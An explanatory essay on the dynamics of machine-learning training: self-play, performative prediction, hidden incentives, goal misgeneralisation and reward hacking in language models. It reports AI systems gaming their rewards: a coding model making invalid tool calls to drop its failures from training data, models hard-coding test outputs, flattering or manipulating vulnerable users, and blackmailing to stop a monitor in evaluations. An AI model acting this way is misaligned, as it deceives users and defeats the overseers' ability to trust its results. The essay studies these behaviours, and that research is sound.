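Reward models for language models usually have the same form as Elo. They give each answer y a score R(y) and predict that people prefer y to y′ with probability σ(R(y) − R(y′)). GRPO, like any other optimiser, can then only train the language model to raise that score.

Even if each rater is consistent, their pooled preferences may not fit any single set of scores. Suppose a third of raters rank three answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds of them prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The fitted scores are all equal, so the reward model predicts an even split for every pair. Disagreement alone can therefore produce cycles, but this example doesn't show how common they are in real preference data. With enough comparisons, one can check whether scores fit by adding the log odds that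 A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. The sum must be zero for every triple of answers.

Nash learning from human feedback replaces the score with a model of the preferences. It looks for a policy that no other policy beats on average, which makes training a symmetric zero-sum game between answers. In the example, the solution gives each answer probability one third. Plain self-play would cycle around that solution, for the same reason as in rock-paper-scissors.

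A KL penalty with reference model π₀ removes the cycle. Suppose the log-probability of each answer rises at a rate equal to its win rate against the current policy π, minus τ log(π/π₀), up to the constant that keeps the probabilities summing to 1. Let π\* be the rest point. The antisymmetry of the game cancels the preference terms, leaving

d KL(π\*‖π)/dt = −τ[KL(π‖π\*) + KL(π\*‖π)]

As in linear TD learning, the distance to the rest point is therefore a Lyapunov function, and this holds for any table of preferences. With the three answers above and a uniform reference, the policy spirals towards the rest point, approaching it at rate τ and rotating at 0.096 radians per unit of time. At τ = 0.01, each turn removes about half of the remaining distance. The policy converges faster with a larger τ, but if the reference is non-uniform, the rest point also moves closer to the reference. The argument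 assumes that training can adjust each answer's probability separately, which a network with shared weights can't do.

### Models that set their own tasks

Self-play can also pair a task setter with a solver. The solver earns reward for correct answers, and the setter often earns it for tasks that the solver gets right about half the time. The two rewards are neither shared nor opposed, so the recurrence theorem doesn't apply. In a small model, such training can improve steadily, stall or cycle.

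Let the solver have skill a and the tasks difficulty d, so that the solver succeeds with probability p = σ(a − d). The solver follows the gradient of p, and the setter follows the gradient of p(1 − p) with a learning rate k times as large. The gap a − d then changes at the rate

p(1 − p)[1 − k(2p − 1)]

If k is above 1, the success rate settles at ½ + 1/(2k) (62.5% for k = 4), and skill keeps rising at a constant rate. If k is 1 or less, the setter can't keep up with the solver, the tasks become too easy, and the solver's progress slows towards zero.

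Training can cycle when there are two kinds of task and the solver can improve at one only by getting worse at the other. Let x be how much better the solver is at the first kind than the second, and let y be the excess of first-kind over second-kind tasks in training. If practice raises x at the rate y, and a setter that targets the solver's weaknesses lowers y at the rate x, then x² + y² is constant, so x and y move around a circle and the solver forgets and relearns the same skills indefinitely.

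The training reward is not a reliable way to tell these cases apart. In the steady case the success rate stays at 62.5% however skilled the solver becomes, so a flat curve doesn't mean progress has stopped. A better check is to save checkpoints and test each on a fixed set of tasks that includes some from the earliest rounds. For games, the equivalent is to play all the checkpoints against each other and look for later ones that lose to earlier ones.

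### When one number is enough

In a game that follows Elo's formula, player v beats player w with probability σ(f(v) − f(w)), and the self-play update is ¼∇f. The rating f is then a true objective and ranks any two checkpoints correctly. Training against a fixed opponent would climb the same function, but its gradient is proportional to the probability of winning times the probability of losing, so it is about 25 times smaller against an opponent 800 points weaker than against an equal. Updating the opponent therefore keeps the steps from becoming too small without changing the direction of training.

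A fully cooperative team also has a single objective, because its members share one reward, which makes the game a potential game. Legacci and colleagues note that the exponential weights algorithm converges in such games in both continuous and discrete time, even when players observe only the payoffs they receive. If the team is two copies of one network with interchangeable roles, the shared reward J satisfies J(v, w) = J(w, v). Freezing one copy with a stop-gradient then gives exactly half the gradient of J(θ, θ), so it changes only the speed of training.

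However, a team's score does not measure how well its members would work with anyone else. If two drivers score 1 for keeping to the same side of the road and 0 otherwise, one training run may settle on the left and another on the right. Both teams would score 1, but a driver from one team paired with a driver from the other would score 0.

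## Models that change the data they are trained on

A model that the public uses can change its own training data, much as a network in self-play changes its opponent. If a website forecasts heavy traffic on a road, some drivers take another route, and the site then records lighter traffic than it would have otherwise. A recommender that shows someone more football articles may make that person more likely to click on football. Each time a company retrains its model on such records, it treats them as given, although the previous model helped produce them.

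### Stable points and optimal points

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ, and assume that deploying the same model always produces the same distribution. If ℓ(z; θ) is the model's loss on an example z, the *performative risk* is its average loss on the data that it brings about:

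PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

A *performatively optimal* point minimises PR. A *performatively stable* point θ_S minimises the average loss on data from D(θ_S), so retraining on that data leaves θ_S unchanged.

One of their examples, with numbers filled in, shows how the two can differ. A model forecasts two equally common kinds of event. For the first kind, it forecasts a probability of 0.5 + θ, and publishing the forecast makes the true probability 0.7 + 0.2θ. For the second, it forecasts 0.5 − θ, and the true probability becomes 0.3 − 0.2θ. The loss is the squared error.

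| | θ | Forecast | True probability | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable point | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal point | 0.33 | 83% | 77% | 0.1833 |

The stable forecast is accurate, but the optimal one is too extreme. A more extreme forecast makes the event more predictable, which lowers the loss by more than the forecast's error raises it.

Retraining by small gradient steps leads to the stable point. The update field is 1.6θ − 0.4, which is the gradient of 0.8θ² − 0.4θ. The gradient claim is therefore true for that function, but not for the performative risk, 0.6θ² − 0.4θ + 0.25, which has a different minimum. The update leaves out the effect of θ on D, as if a stop-gradient had been applied to the data. A textbook policy gradient includes the corresponding term because the program can compute how its policy's action probabilities depend on θ, but a forecaster usually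 doesn't know how D depends on θ.

### When retraining converges

The convergence condition of Perdomo and colleagues uses three numbers:

- ε limits how sensitive the data are to the model. If θ moves by a distance d, the data distribution moves by at most εd in earth mover's distance, the least average distance over which one would have to shift probability to turn one distribution into the other.
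- β limits how fast the gradient of the loss changes, per unit of change in either the parameters or the data.
- γ is a lower limit on the upward curvature of the loss in every direction. A loss with a positive γ is called strongly convex.

Suppose each round trains to completion. Changing the deployed model by d moves the data by at most εd, which changes the gradient by at most βεd. Because the curvature is at least γ, the new minimum moves by at most (εβ/γ)d. If ε < γ/β, the factor εβ/γ is below 1, so each round brings any two models closer together, and retraining converges to a unique stable point.

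*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, stresses that convergence is not guaranteed if any of the three assumptions fails. Perdomo and colleagues give a counterexample without strong convexity, in which the loss is yθ, θ lies between −1 and 1, and y always equals εθ. Retraining to completion makes θ jump between 1 and −1 forever, however small ε is. The jumps happen because each round trains to completion. With small steps, the update field is εθ, and θ shrinks smoothly to the stable point at zero.

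Neural networks rarely have a loss that is strongly convex in their weights, so the theorem doesn't cover them directly.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that, even when the convergence condition holds, the unique stable point that retraining reaches can maximise the performative risk. For example, suppose z always equals 0.8θ and the loss is θ²/2 − zθ. Each retraining multiplies θ by 0.8, so θ converges to zero. But the performative risk is −0.3θ², which is highest at zero.

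Adding z²/2 to this loss gives half the squared error, ½(z − θ)². The added term doesn't contain θ, so every update stays the same, but the performative risk becomes 0.02θ², which is lowest at zero. The same sequence of updates can lead to the best point under one loss and the worst under another.

Perdomo and colleagues also prove that stable and optimal points are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data. The points are therefore close together if ε is small. If θ must lie between −1 and 1 in the example with the loss θ²/2 − zθ, the bound is 1.6 and the actual distance is 1.

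### Two forecasts that affect each other

With two parameters, retraining can also fail to have a potential. Suppose a transport authority publishes weekly forecasts of the number of ticket inspections and the number of passengers who travel without paying. Let a and b measure how far these forecasts are above their stable levels, in suitable units. When the authority forecasts more fare-dodging, managers send more inspectors, which shifts the average number of inspections by 0.8b. When it forecasts more inspections, more passengers pay, which shifts the average amount of fare-dodging by −0.8a. If the loss is half the squared error, the update field is

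F(a, b) = (a − 0.8b, b + 0.8a)

The Jacobian of F has rows (1, −0.8) and (0.8, 1). The cross derivatives have opposite signs, so F has no potential. The eigenvalues are 1 ± 0.8i, so retraining by small steps spirals into the stable point. The distance to that point shrinks by a factor of about 2,600 over one full turn. If each week's training instead runs to completion, (a, b) becomes (0.8b, −0.8a), which is a quarter turn with a 20% reduction in distance. For example, forecasts that start at (1, 0) move to (0, −0.8) and then to (−0.64, 0).

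The descent claim still holds, because the performative risk, 0.82(a² + b²) plus a constant, falls all along the spiral. But by Bárta's test, the complex eigenvalues rule out steepest descent in any metric that is continuous at the stable point. The stable point is also optimal in this example, because the forecasts shift the averages of the two quantities without changing how widely they vary.

Changing one sign restores the potential. Suppose the forecasts are of stallholders and shoppers at a market, and each group comes in larger numbers when the other's forecast is high. Then both shifts are positive, the update field is (a − 0.8b, b − 0.8a), and training is gradient descent on

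(a² + b²)/2 − 0.8ab

A potential doesn't make retraining more likely to converge, as stronger reactions show:

| Shifts per unit of the other forecast | Potential? | Each round trained to completion | Small steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.8 and −0.8 | No | Converges | Converge |
| +5 and −5 | No | Diverges | Converge, if below 0.077 |
| +0.8 and +0.8 | Yes | Converges | Converge |
| +1.2 and +1.2 | Yes | Diverges | Diverge |

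In the last row, a high forecast for either group raises the numbers in the other, and the potential has no lower bound. Perdomo and colleagues also have a theorem for small steps, but its sufficient condition is strict. In these examples it requires ε to be below ½, so the theorem covers none of the four rows.

A single forecast can spiral if people react to it slowly. Suppose raising a traffic forecast θ by one unit eventually lowers average traffic m by 0.8, but drivers change their habits gradually. Training doesn't set m, but θ influences m and m influences later updates to θ, so a test for a potential should include both. If θ and m adjust at the same speed, their joint field has a Jacobian with rows (1, −1) and (0.8, 1) and eigenvalues 1 ± 0.89i. The complex eigenvalues produce the spiral, and the unequal off-diagonal entries mean that the joint field has no potential. A test that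 left out m would wrongly find one.

### Tests for hidden incentives

In the first example, a model could lower its performative risk by exaggerating, but retraining doesn't produce a model that exaggerates. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, call such an incentive hidden, meaning that changing the data would improve the learner's score but the learner behaves as if the incentive were absent. They built two small tests to find out when learners respond to such incentives.

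In the supervised test, the learner predicts two random numbers with mean zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. However, if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be zero in the next round. This adds at least 0.25 to the current round's squared error but removes the first number's variance from the next round's error. A prediction just above 0.5 therefore lowers the total error over the two rounds when that variance is above 0.25.

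In the reinforcement-learning test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Compared with defecting, cooperating lowers the current reward by ½ and raises the next round's reward by 1. Constant cooperation earns 0 per round, and constant defection earns −½. The agent has a discount factor of zero, so it should respond only to the current reward and defect.

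A learner fails either test if it gives up present performance to improve its future data. Ordinary gradient training almost never failed. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the weakest fifth with copies of the strongest fifth, including their weights, and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. The loss and the rewards stayed the same, but learners in large populations often failed both tests.

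The third experiment was a toy news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small network learned to predict which article each user would click, and its predictions determined which article appeared at the top. The simulated users were programmed to become more interested in topics they saw, and to come back more often if they liked the top article. With population-based training, the network became accurate sooner, but users' interests also drifted faster and further, and the audience narrowed more quickly towards a single type of user.

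Faster learning might explain some of this drift, but when Krueger and colleagues compared runs at equal accuracy, population-based training still produced more drift above 60% accuracy, though less below it. They built the feedback into the simulation, so the results show how a training method can exploit such feedback, but not how strong it is on real news sites.

### How an outer loop restores the incentive

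The prisoner's dilemma shows the mechanism in one line. Let p be the agent's present probability of cooperating, and p′ its probability in the previous round. The expected reward is

p′ − p/2 − ½

The inner update treats p′ as fixed, so it computes a slope of −½ and lowers p. Population-based training compares learners, each with its own history. If a learner's policy has hardly changed since the previous round, p′ is close to p and its expected reward is about (p − 1)/2, which rises with p at the rate ½. The outer loop therefore favours cooperation, although it uses the same rewards. Similarly, if we choose the forecaster that scores best on the data it brought about, we select for low performative risk.

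Learners also failed when population-based training compared them after every step, so the outer loop does not need to measure performance over a longer period to have an effect. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated a step ago, so its present reward is already higher. Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five cooperating agents, one of which switches to defection. The defector earns ½, and the program copies it over another agent. In the next round, the new copy earns ½ and the original defector earns −½, so the program overwrites the original with the new copy, and defection never reaches the other three agents.

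Two control experiments separated the effect of a longer interval from the effect of this correlation. In the first, the outer loop was a policy-gradient method that maximised the total reward over each interval, and agents cooperated only if the interval was longer than one step. The second had no outer loop and used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, again with a discount factor of zero. Its agents usually repeated their last move, so their estimates gave extra weight to the rewards for repeated cooperation and repeated defection. With a specially chosen starting memory and state, they kept cooperating most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. Without those starting conditions, they always learned to defect.

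Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called *context swapping*, which moves the learners between copies of the environment, as often as every step. If a learner improves the future data in its copy, the next learner there gets the benefit. Swapping brought the results of both tests close to those of ordinary training, although with ten learners and comparisons at every step, up to 20% of moves were still cooperative. It also stopped Q-learning from settling on cooperation. It didn't reduce the drift in the news recommender. Krueger and colleagues suggest that swapping is unsuitable there because the copies of the environment diverge, and a good recommender for one audience may be a bad one for another.

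### Fitting the world without steering it

Abram Demski's essay *Partial Agency* (2019) gives a different reason why ordinary supervised learning shouldn't steer its data. Suppose a network could make a later question much easier by giving a slightly worse answer to an earlier one. The gradient on the earlier question weakens the parts of the network that gave the worse answer. The gradient on the later question strengthens whatever parts give the easy answer, whether or not they helped to make it easy. Parts that didn't help can therefore benefit, and Demski compares them to parasites. Steering tends to disappear unless the same parts happen to give both answers.

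Demski uses the term partial agency for optimisation that works through some channels of influence and ignores others. A predictor of this kind adjusts its beliefs to fit the world but doesn't change the world to make them true. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, gives earlier actions credit for later rewards. Demski calls these intuitions very rough and asks whether the argument can be made formal.

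In the essay's comments, one reader attributes the effect to the assumption that training examples are independent. Demski replies that the parasite argument also applies to Solomonoff induction, an idealised predictor that doesn't make this assumption. Solomonoff induction scores every hypothesis on the same data, so a hypothesis that sacrifices nothing can benefit when another makes the data easier to predict.

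Krueger's experiments support the argument for a single learner that trains by gradient descent, and show where it stops applying. A learner can benefit from another's steering only if it has access to the data that the other has made easier. In population-based training without swapping, each learner has its own copy of the environment, so a learner that steers keeps the whole benefit. Swapping gives that benefit to other learners, and steering then became rare in the two small tests.

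Another reader of the essay objected that evolutionary algorithms might favour models that sacrifice present performance for future gains. Demski doubted that the effect would last, and the reader later withdrew the argument. The experiments by Krueger and colleagues suggest that the objection was right for selection among candidates with separate environments, at least over runs of the length they tried. The Q-learning result is another exception, since a third of those agents mostly cooperated even though they had no outer loop and ignored future rewards.

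A learner can also have a large effect on the world without any incentive to steer it. Suppose that publishing a forecast p of a bank's failure makes the true probability σ(8p − 4), because customers withdraw their money when they expect it to fail. Retraining then lowers a forecast that starts at 40% to 2%, and raises one that starts at 60% to 98%. Both final forecasts are accurate and have the same loss, so the starting forecast alone determines whether the bank is likely to fail. *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* shows that retraining methods of this kind lead to self-fulfilling predictions, and warns that a predictor might also influence outcomes to find such a prediction.

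### Language models trained on users' reactions

Some companies now train language models on the reactions of the people who use them. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (a post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, dated March 2026 by Daily Dose of DS) describes how Cursor, a code-editor company, does this with its coding model. Cursor deploys a version, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the weights, tests the result, and can deploy a new version every five hours. In live comparisons, users kept 2.28% more of the model's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

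The model also learned to alter its own training data. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a command to read a file. The model started making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which removed those failures from the data. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. At another point, the model avoided risky edits by asking questions instead, because the reward didn't penalise code it never wrote.

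Neither problem needed an outer loop. The broken call and the penalty it avoided belonged to the same interaction, so the ordinary policy gradient already favoured the behaviour. A hidden incentive would be to make changes that increase reward in later interactions, such as making users easier to please. Jackson and colleagues say feedback usually arrives within an hour, but they expect longer tasks in future. If feedback took longer to arrive, more of the model's influence on the user would fall within a single interaction, where it can affect the update.

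An earlier Cursor model, Tab, suggests code as people type. Cursor reports that a new version makes 21% fewer suggestions and that users accept them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes over the same amount of typing, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). The acceptance rate would then have risen mostly because the selection of suggestions shown to users changed. That may be an improvement, since bad suggestions are distracting, but the acceptance rate alone overstates the increase in useful code.

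*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training a Meta chatbot to earn more heart reactions, which users gave to about 0.1% of messages. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these reactions, then combined it, at different weights, with rewards for helpfulness and safety. In live tests, the version that gave hearts the most weight received 28% more of them than the baseline. Its tone became more positive, but its helpfulness and safety scores fell. Heavy optimisation for hearts could also produce repeated farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

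Before this training, the reward model had predicted differences in heart reactions between ten earlier versions with a correlation of 0.95. None of those versions had been trained directly for hearts, so the correlation couldn't show how accurate the predictions would be for a version that was.

Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found that models trained with simulated users reliably learned to manipulate or deceive them for better feedback. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to target them and behaved appropriately with everyone else. Such behaviour could easily go unnoticed in scores averaged across all users.

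Live comparisons between versions can also act as an outer loop. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks may have contributed to this behaviour. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because users in a small live test seemed to like it. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. An earlier post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

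This is good evidence that selection by user approval can reinforce a fault in the training reward, but weak evidence of a hidden incentive to change users, because people may reward flattery immediately, without any lasting change in what they want.

The design of a live test affects whether such an incentive could operate. Han and colleagues assigned each user to one version of the chatbot, so if a version gradually made its users more generous with hearts, its own score would rise. Assigning versions at random for each conversation would spread that benefit across all versions, much as context swapping does. A single choice among three versions exerts far less selection pressure than population-based training, but repeating such choices for years increases it. To measure the effect directly, a company could keep one group of users on an old version and another on the retrained versions,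 then give both groups the same model and compare their reactions.

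## What the answer lets one predict about the trained system

People often predict how a trained network will behave from the loss L that its designers chose. The reasoning has four steps:

1. Training lowers L.
2. So the finished network scores well on L.
3. So it will behave as L rewards in new situations.
4. So it pursues L.

The first step, the claim that training lowers the loss L, is the only one that depends on whether training is scalar-reducible. Descent in any metric is enough. Training can lower L and still stall before the score is good, but we can check the score by measuring L on the finished network. That measurement is valid whatever process produced the weights, even one that fails the symmetry test. GANs and self-play have no fixed L to measure until someone chooses one, such as exploitability.

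Predictions about how the network will behave in new situations, or about what it pursues, can be wrong even when every update follows the exact gradient of the loss.

### Different goals with the same gradient

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses the term *base objective* for the criterion by which training selects between networks. In reinforcement learning this is usually the expected return. The paper describes an agent that earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door, in mazes where every door is red. If nothing else in the mazes is red, a reward for reaching something red would always equal the reward for reaching a door. The two rewards then give the same expected return J(θ) at every setting of the parameters, and so the same gradient. Training with either reward, from the same starting weights and with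 the same random numbers, produces the same network. If that network later meets a blue door and a red object that isn't a door, we can't tell from J which one it will approach.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues produced *goal misgeneralisation* in trained agents in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), meaning that the agents stayed competent in a new environment but appeared to pursue a different reward. One test used CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels, in which the agent earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

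Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. On that mixture, an agent that ignored the coin would lose at most 0.2 points out of 10, so a nearly perfect training score doesn't show which goal the agent has learned. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

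*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes minimising a different scalar, the agent's largest expected regret. Regret on a level is the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score there. In the 2% mixture, ignoring the coin lowers the average score only slightly but can lose the agent up to 10 points on a single level. The paper shows that goal misgeneralisation is possible when training approximately maximises expected reward, but not when it approximately minimises the largest expected regret. In its grid-world experiments, agents trained with current regret-based methods misgeneralised less than agents trained the standard way, though these methods didn't always find the minimax policy. The approach can help only if the two goals call for different behaviour on some of the possible levels.

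When the reward fits more than one goal, other details of training determine which one the agent learns, and their effects are hard to predict. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so colour mattered more than shape. But in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that shape usually mattered more than colour in their mazes. Both groups trained agents from pixels with PPO, so neither the reward nor the algorithm explains the difference.

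### Does a trained system pursue its reward?

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser only if it searches internally through options for those that score well on an objective it represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimiser, because it doesn't search for ways to do so. If a network is an optimiser, the objective it uses is its *mesa-objective*, which may differ from the base objective. A system's *behavioural objective* is the one its behaviour appears to optimise. Every system has one, including a bottle cap, so a high score on L is weak evidence that a network represents L.

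A trained network may not have a single goal. In Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agent, the component that chose actions and the component that estimated future reward had learned different proxies for reaching the coin.

Some alignment researchers argue that trained policies do not, in general, aim at reward. In a policy gradient, the reward only multiplies ∇log π, which makes the actions that led to the reward more likely whether or not the policy has any concept of reward. Selecting for reward also selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies it, such as reaching a door. And a huge reward for tampering with the scoring program has no effect on a policy that never tampers, because that policy never receives the reward.

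Their critics reply that a simple training algorithm can produce a network that runs a more sophisticated one. Suppose one of two levers gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, and they swap with probability 0.1 before each pull. A network without memory can't average more than 0.5 per pull. A network that receives its last action and reward as inputs can learn to repeat an action that was rewarded and switch after one that wasn't, which gets the reward 90% of the time. It keeps adapting to the swaps even with its weights frozen. The same policy gradient can train both networks, so knowing the algorithm isn't enough to tell whether reward guides the finished policy.

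Language models make reward-directed reasoning more likely than it was in older agents, because they have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins. A toy model in *physics of rl toy scaling laws for the emergence of reward* gives conditions under which such reasoning would spread. The policy reasons about how to get reward with probability p, and its expected reward on a task is

ps + (1 − p)l

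where s is its success rate when it reasons about reward and l its success rate when it relies on skills specific to the task. Reward-seeking tends to win if it starts out more successful and carries over better from one task to another.

We can estimate how many tasks this takes in a simplified case. Suppose s is 1, K tasks share the same p but each has its own l, and training is gradient ascent on the logits of p and l. While p is small, 1/p falls by K times the integral of 1 − l over time. That integral is about 5.6 as l rises from 50% to 99%. If p starts at 1 in 1,000, it takes at least about 180 tasks for reward-seeking to take over before the local skills reach 99%. With 10 tasks, p is still about 1 in 940 when the local skills reach 99%.

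Training in this case is exact gradient ascent on the total reward, which ends near its maximum with either 10 or 200 tasks. One therefore can't tell from the total reward whether a policy thinks about reward. The post warns against taking the model's details seriously, because its assumptions are untested, but adds that reward-seeking reasoning has emerged in real training runs.

*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* defends a more limited kind of prediction from reward, which involves identifying patterns of reasoning that would cause training to keep them. It describes at least three: patterns that aim at reward or at being selected, patterns that seek long-term power and treat reward as a means, and collections of narrower habits that fit the training tasks. All three could produce the same highly rewarded behaviour in training but very different behaviour afterwards.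 The essay acknowledges that this approach leaves out how reflection might change an AI's motivations.

The most defensible position is that reward is a good guide to how a model will behave on tasks like those in training, but not to why it behaves that way. For example, a coding model that hard-codes the answers to its tests might be seeking reward, or it might only have learned to make tests pass.

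### One reward, several outcomes

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) compared models that earned their reward in the same way but behaved differently elsewhere. They used GRPO to train the language model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 coding problems whose tests they had made incorrect. The model could pass by *reward hacking*, which here meant ending the program before the tests ran or hard-coding the expected outputs, and its prompt contained hints about both methods. By the end of training, models that had learned to hack did so nearly 100% of the time.

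Jose and Stastny then measured misbehaviour in unrelated situations. They averaged ten scores, including how often the model used blackmail to stop a monitoring system and how often it framed a colleague. Without precautions, the five runs scored between 0.25 and 0.36. When the training prompt described hacking as acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting, the models still hacked but scored about the same as models that had never learned to hack.

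In four other runs, the researchers first trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then spoke more favourably of hacking, even when challenged. But after the same reinforcement learning, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than with no precautions.

The runs with and without the documents had the same expected-return function J(θ), because they used the same problems, prompts and scoring rule and differed only in their starting weights. They also stopped at similar rewards, because once every answer in a group succeeds, GRPO's advantages become zero and the reward no longer changes the weights. Inoculation prompting is a less exact comparison, because the prompt is part of the model's input and changing it changes J.

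The two sets of scores don't overlap, and a permutation test gives p = 0.008, the lowest value possible with so few runs. The documents had already raised the blackmail score before reinforcement learning, but the difference remains when that score is excluded (p = 0.016). The experiment covers only one model and one environment. Jose and Stastny also cite a replication by the UK AI Security Institute that found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting in the models it tested.

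Starting weights can also affect the trained system predictably. When Jose and Stastny used documents that linked reward hacking to consequentialist ethics, the resulting reward-hacking models gave more consequentialist answers to moral questions. They suggest that such documents can create a new association more easily than override an old one.

### Predicting without a single loss

Training can be predictable even when it doesn't minimise a single loss. The updates of tabular TD learning on the three-state cycle aren't the gradient of any function, but its estimates still converge to the correct values. In the xy game, parameters that start at (3, 4) stay at distance 5 from the equilibrium under gradient flow, so neither parameter ever exceeds 5 in absolute value. In rock-paper-scissors, the current policy cycles, but its average over time approaches the equilibrium.

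Brown and Young predict behaviour from an agent's whole training history. Each of their agents was trained in one or two stages, and in each stage it learned to reach an object with a particular colour and shape. They then placed 108 agents in mazes containing two objects, with 276 possible pairs. They gave each object a single score, as Elo does for players. For 89.7% of held-out pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often, although nothing in training required preferences to be this consistent.

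To predict these preferences, they represent an agent by a few hidden variables and simulate gradient ascent on those variables through the training stages in order. They report accurate predictions even for types of training history they didn't use to fit the method. The method works in simple mazes, where the researchers chose the features that could matter. Nobody knows in advance what the corresponding variables would be in a large language model.

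The type of motion determines what we can predict from the training dynamics:

| Type of training | What one may predict | What to monitor | How to choose a checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient of L | Approach to a critical point of L; which one depends on the starting weights | L, and performance on held-out data | Best held-out performance |
| Descent on V in another metric | Approach to a critical point of V; the metric can affect which one | V, which may differ from the loss in the code | V for progress, held-out tests for quality |
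| Convergent spiral | The rest point, and near it the speed and period of the spiral | Scores averaged over a full turn | A late checkpoint, tested on held-out data |
| Cycle | The range and the long-run average; both can depend on the starting weights and the opponents | Results against all earlier checkpoints, and a fixed set of tests | In a two-player zero-sum game, a mixture of checkpoints; otherwise the best worst-case result |
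| Chaos | The range and long-run statistics, but not the weights at a distant step | The spread of scores over time and across repeated runs | Best result on fixed tests; a repeat run may not reproduce it |

These predictions concern the weights and their scores on known tasks. Even in the top row, training cannot distinguish the coin from the end of the level if the two always occur together.

A smooth rise in reward can also lead someone to choose the wrong checkpoint. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) studies language models whose reward comes from a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. On a medical test, the model's score on the training criteria rose to 72%, but its "gold" score, a stand-in for true quality, peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had fallen by step 600. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak. In both cases, the checkpoint with the highest reward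 was a worse model than the one where the gold score peaked.

The turning point is hard to predict. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used deliberately biased rewards, such as ones that favoured answers containing self-praise. The biased reward kept rising while an unbiased one fell or levelled off, but the step at which they diverged varied greatly. Some of the affected models lost little on a general benchmark, so a broad test can also miss the damage.

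The highest score among many checkpoints tends to be an overestimate. If 20 checkpoints are equally good and each measured score has a standard error of one point, the highest score will be about 1.9 points too high on average. The final estimate therefore needs fresh test data. If the scores come from users whom the model has influenced, choosing checkpoints by score can also restore the hidden incentives described in the previous section.

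### An open language model, stage by stage

OLMo 2 1B is a one-billion-parameter language model that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025 with its training data. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) repeats the later part of its training and lists the objective at each stage:

| Stage | Scalar | Where it is only approximate |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and mid-training | Average cross-entropy of the next token, plus a small penalty that keeps the logits in range | Adam's rescaling, decoupled weight decay and minibatch noise |
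| Supervised fine-tuning | Average cross-entropy of the assistant's tokens | Adam's rescaling and minibatch noise |
| Preference training | A loss on fixed pairs of better and worse responses | Adam's rescaling and minibatch noise; the pairs stand in for human preferences |
| Reinforcement learning, in two parts | An increasing function of the success rate, minus a KL penalty | Group size, averaging by length, the KL estimator, and any clipping or reuse of samples |

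In pretraining, the loss on held-out text is a good measure of progress and of how well the model predicts similar text. We can't tell from it whether the model will answer a question or continue it. Lambert gives the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to Llama 3.1 405B before post-training. The model supplies the name and then continues with loosely related facts, as a web page might. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, answers in two sentences.

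Supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of loss on example conversations. The program averages the loss within each micro-batch, a small group of examples processed together. A token in a micro-batch with 100 assistant tokens therefore counts ten times as much as one in a micro-batch with 1,000. Training still minimises one loss, though with different weights, because the lengths come from fixed data. In GRPO, the model determines the lengths, so dividing by length can mean that no single loss has a gradient that matches the updates. When choosing a checkpoint, one should test the model's own answers as well as measure its loss on the examples.

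The preference stage uses *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. For each response, let m be the average over its tokens of log(π/π₀), where π₀ is the reference model from the previous stage. The loss for a pair is

−log σ(5(m₊ − m₋))

where m₊ belongs to the preferred response and m₋ to the other. The pairs and π₀ are fixed, so this is an ordinary function of the parameters, and its gradient passes the symmetry test.

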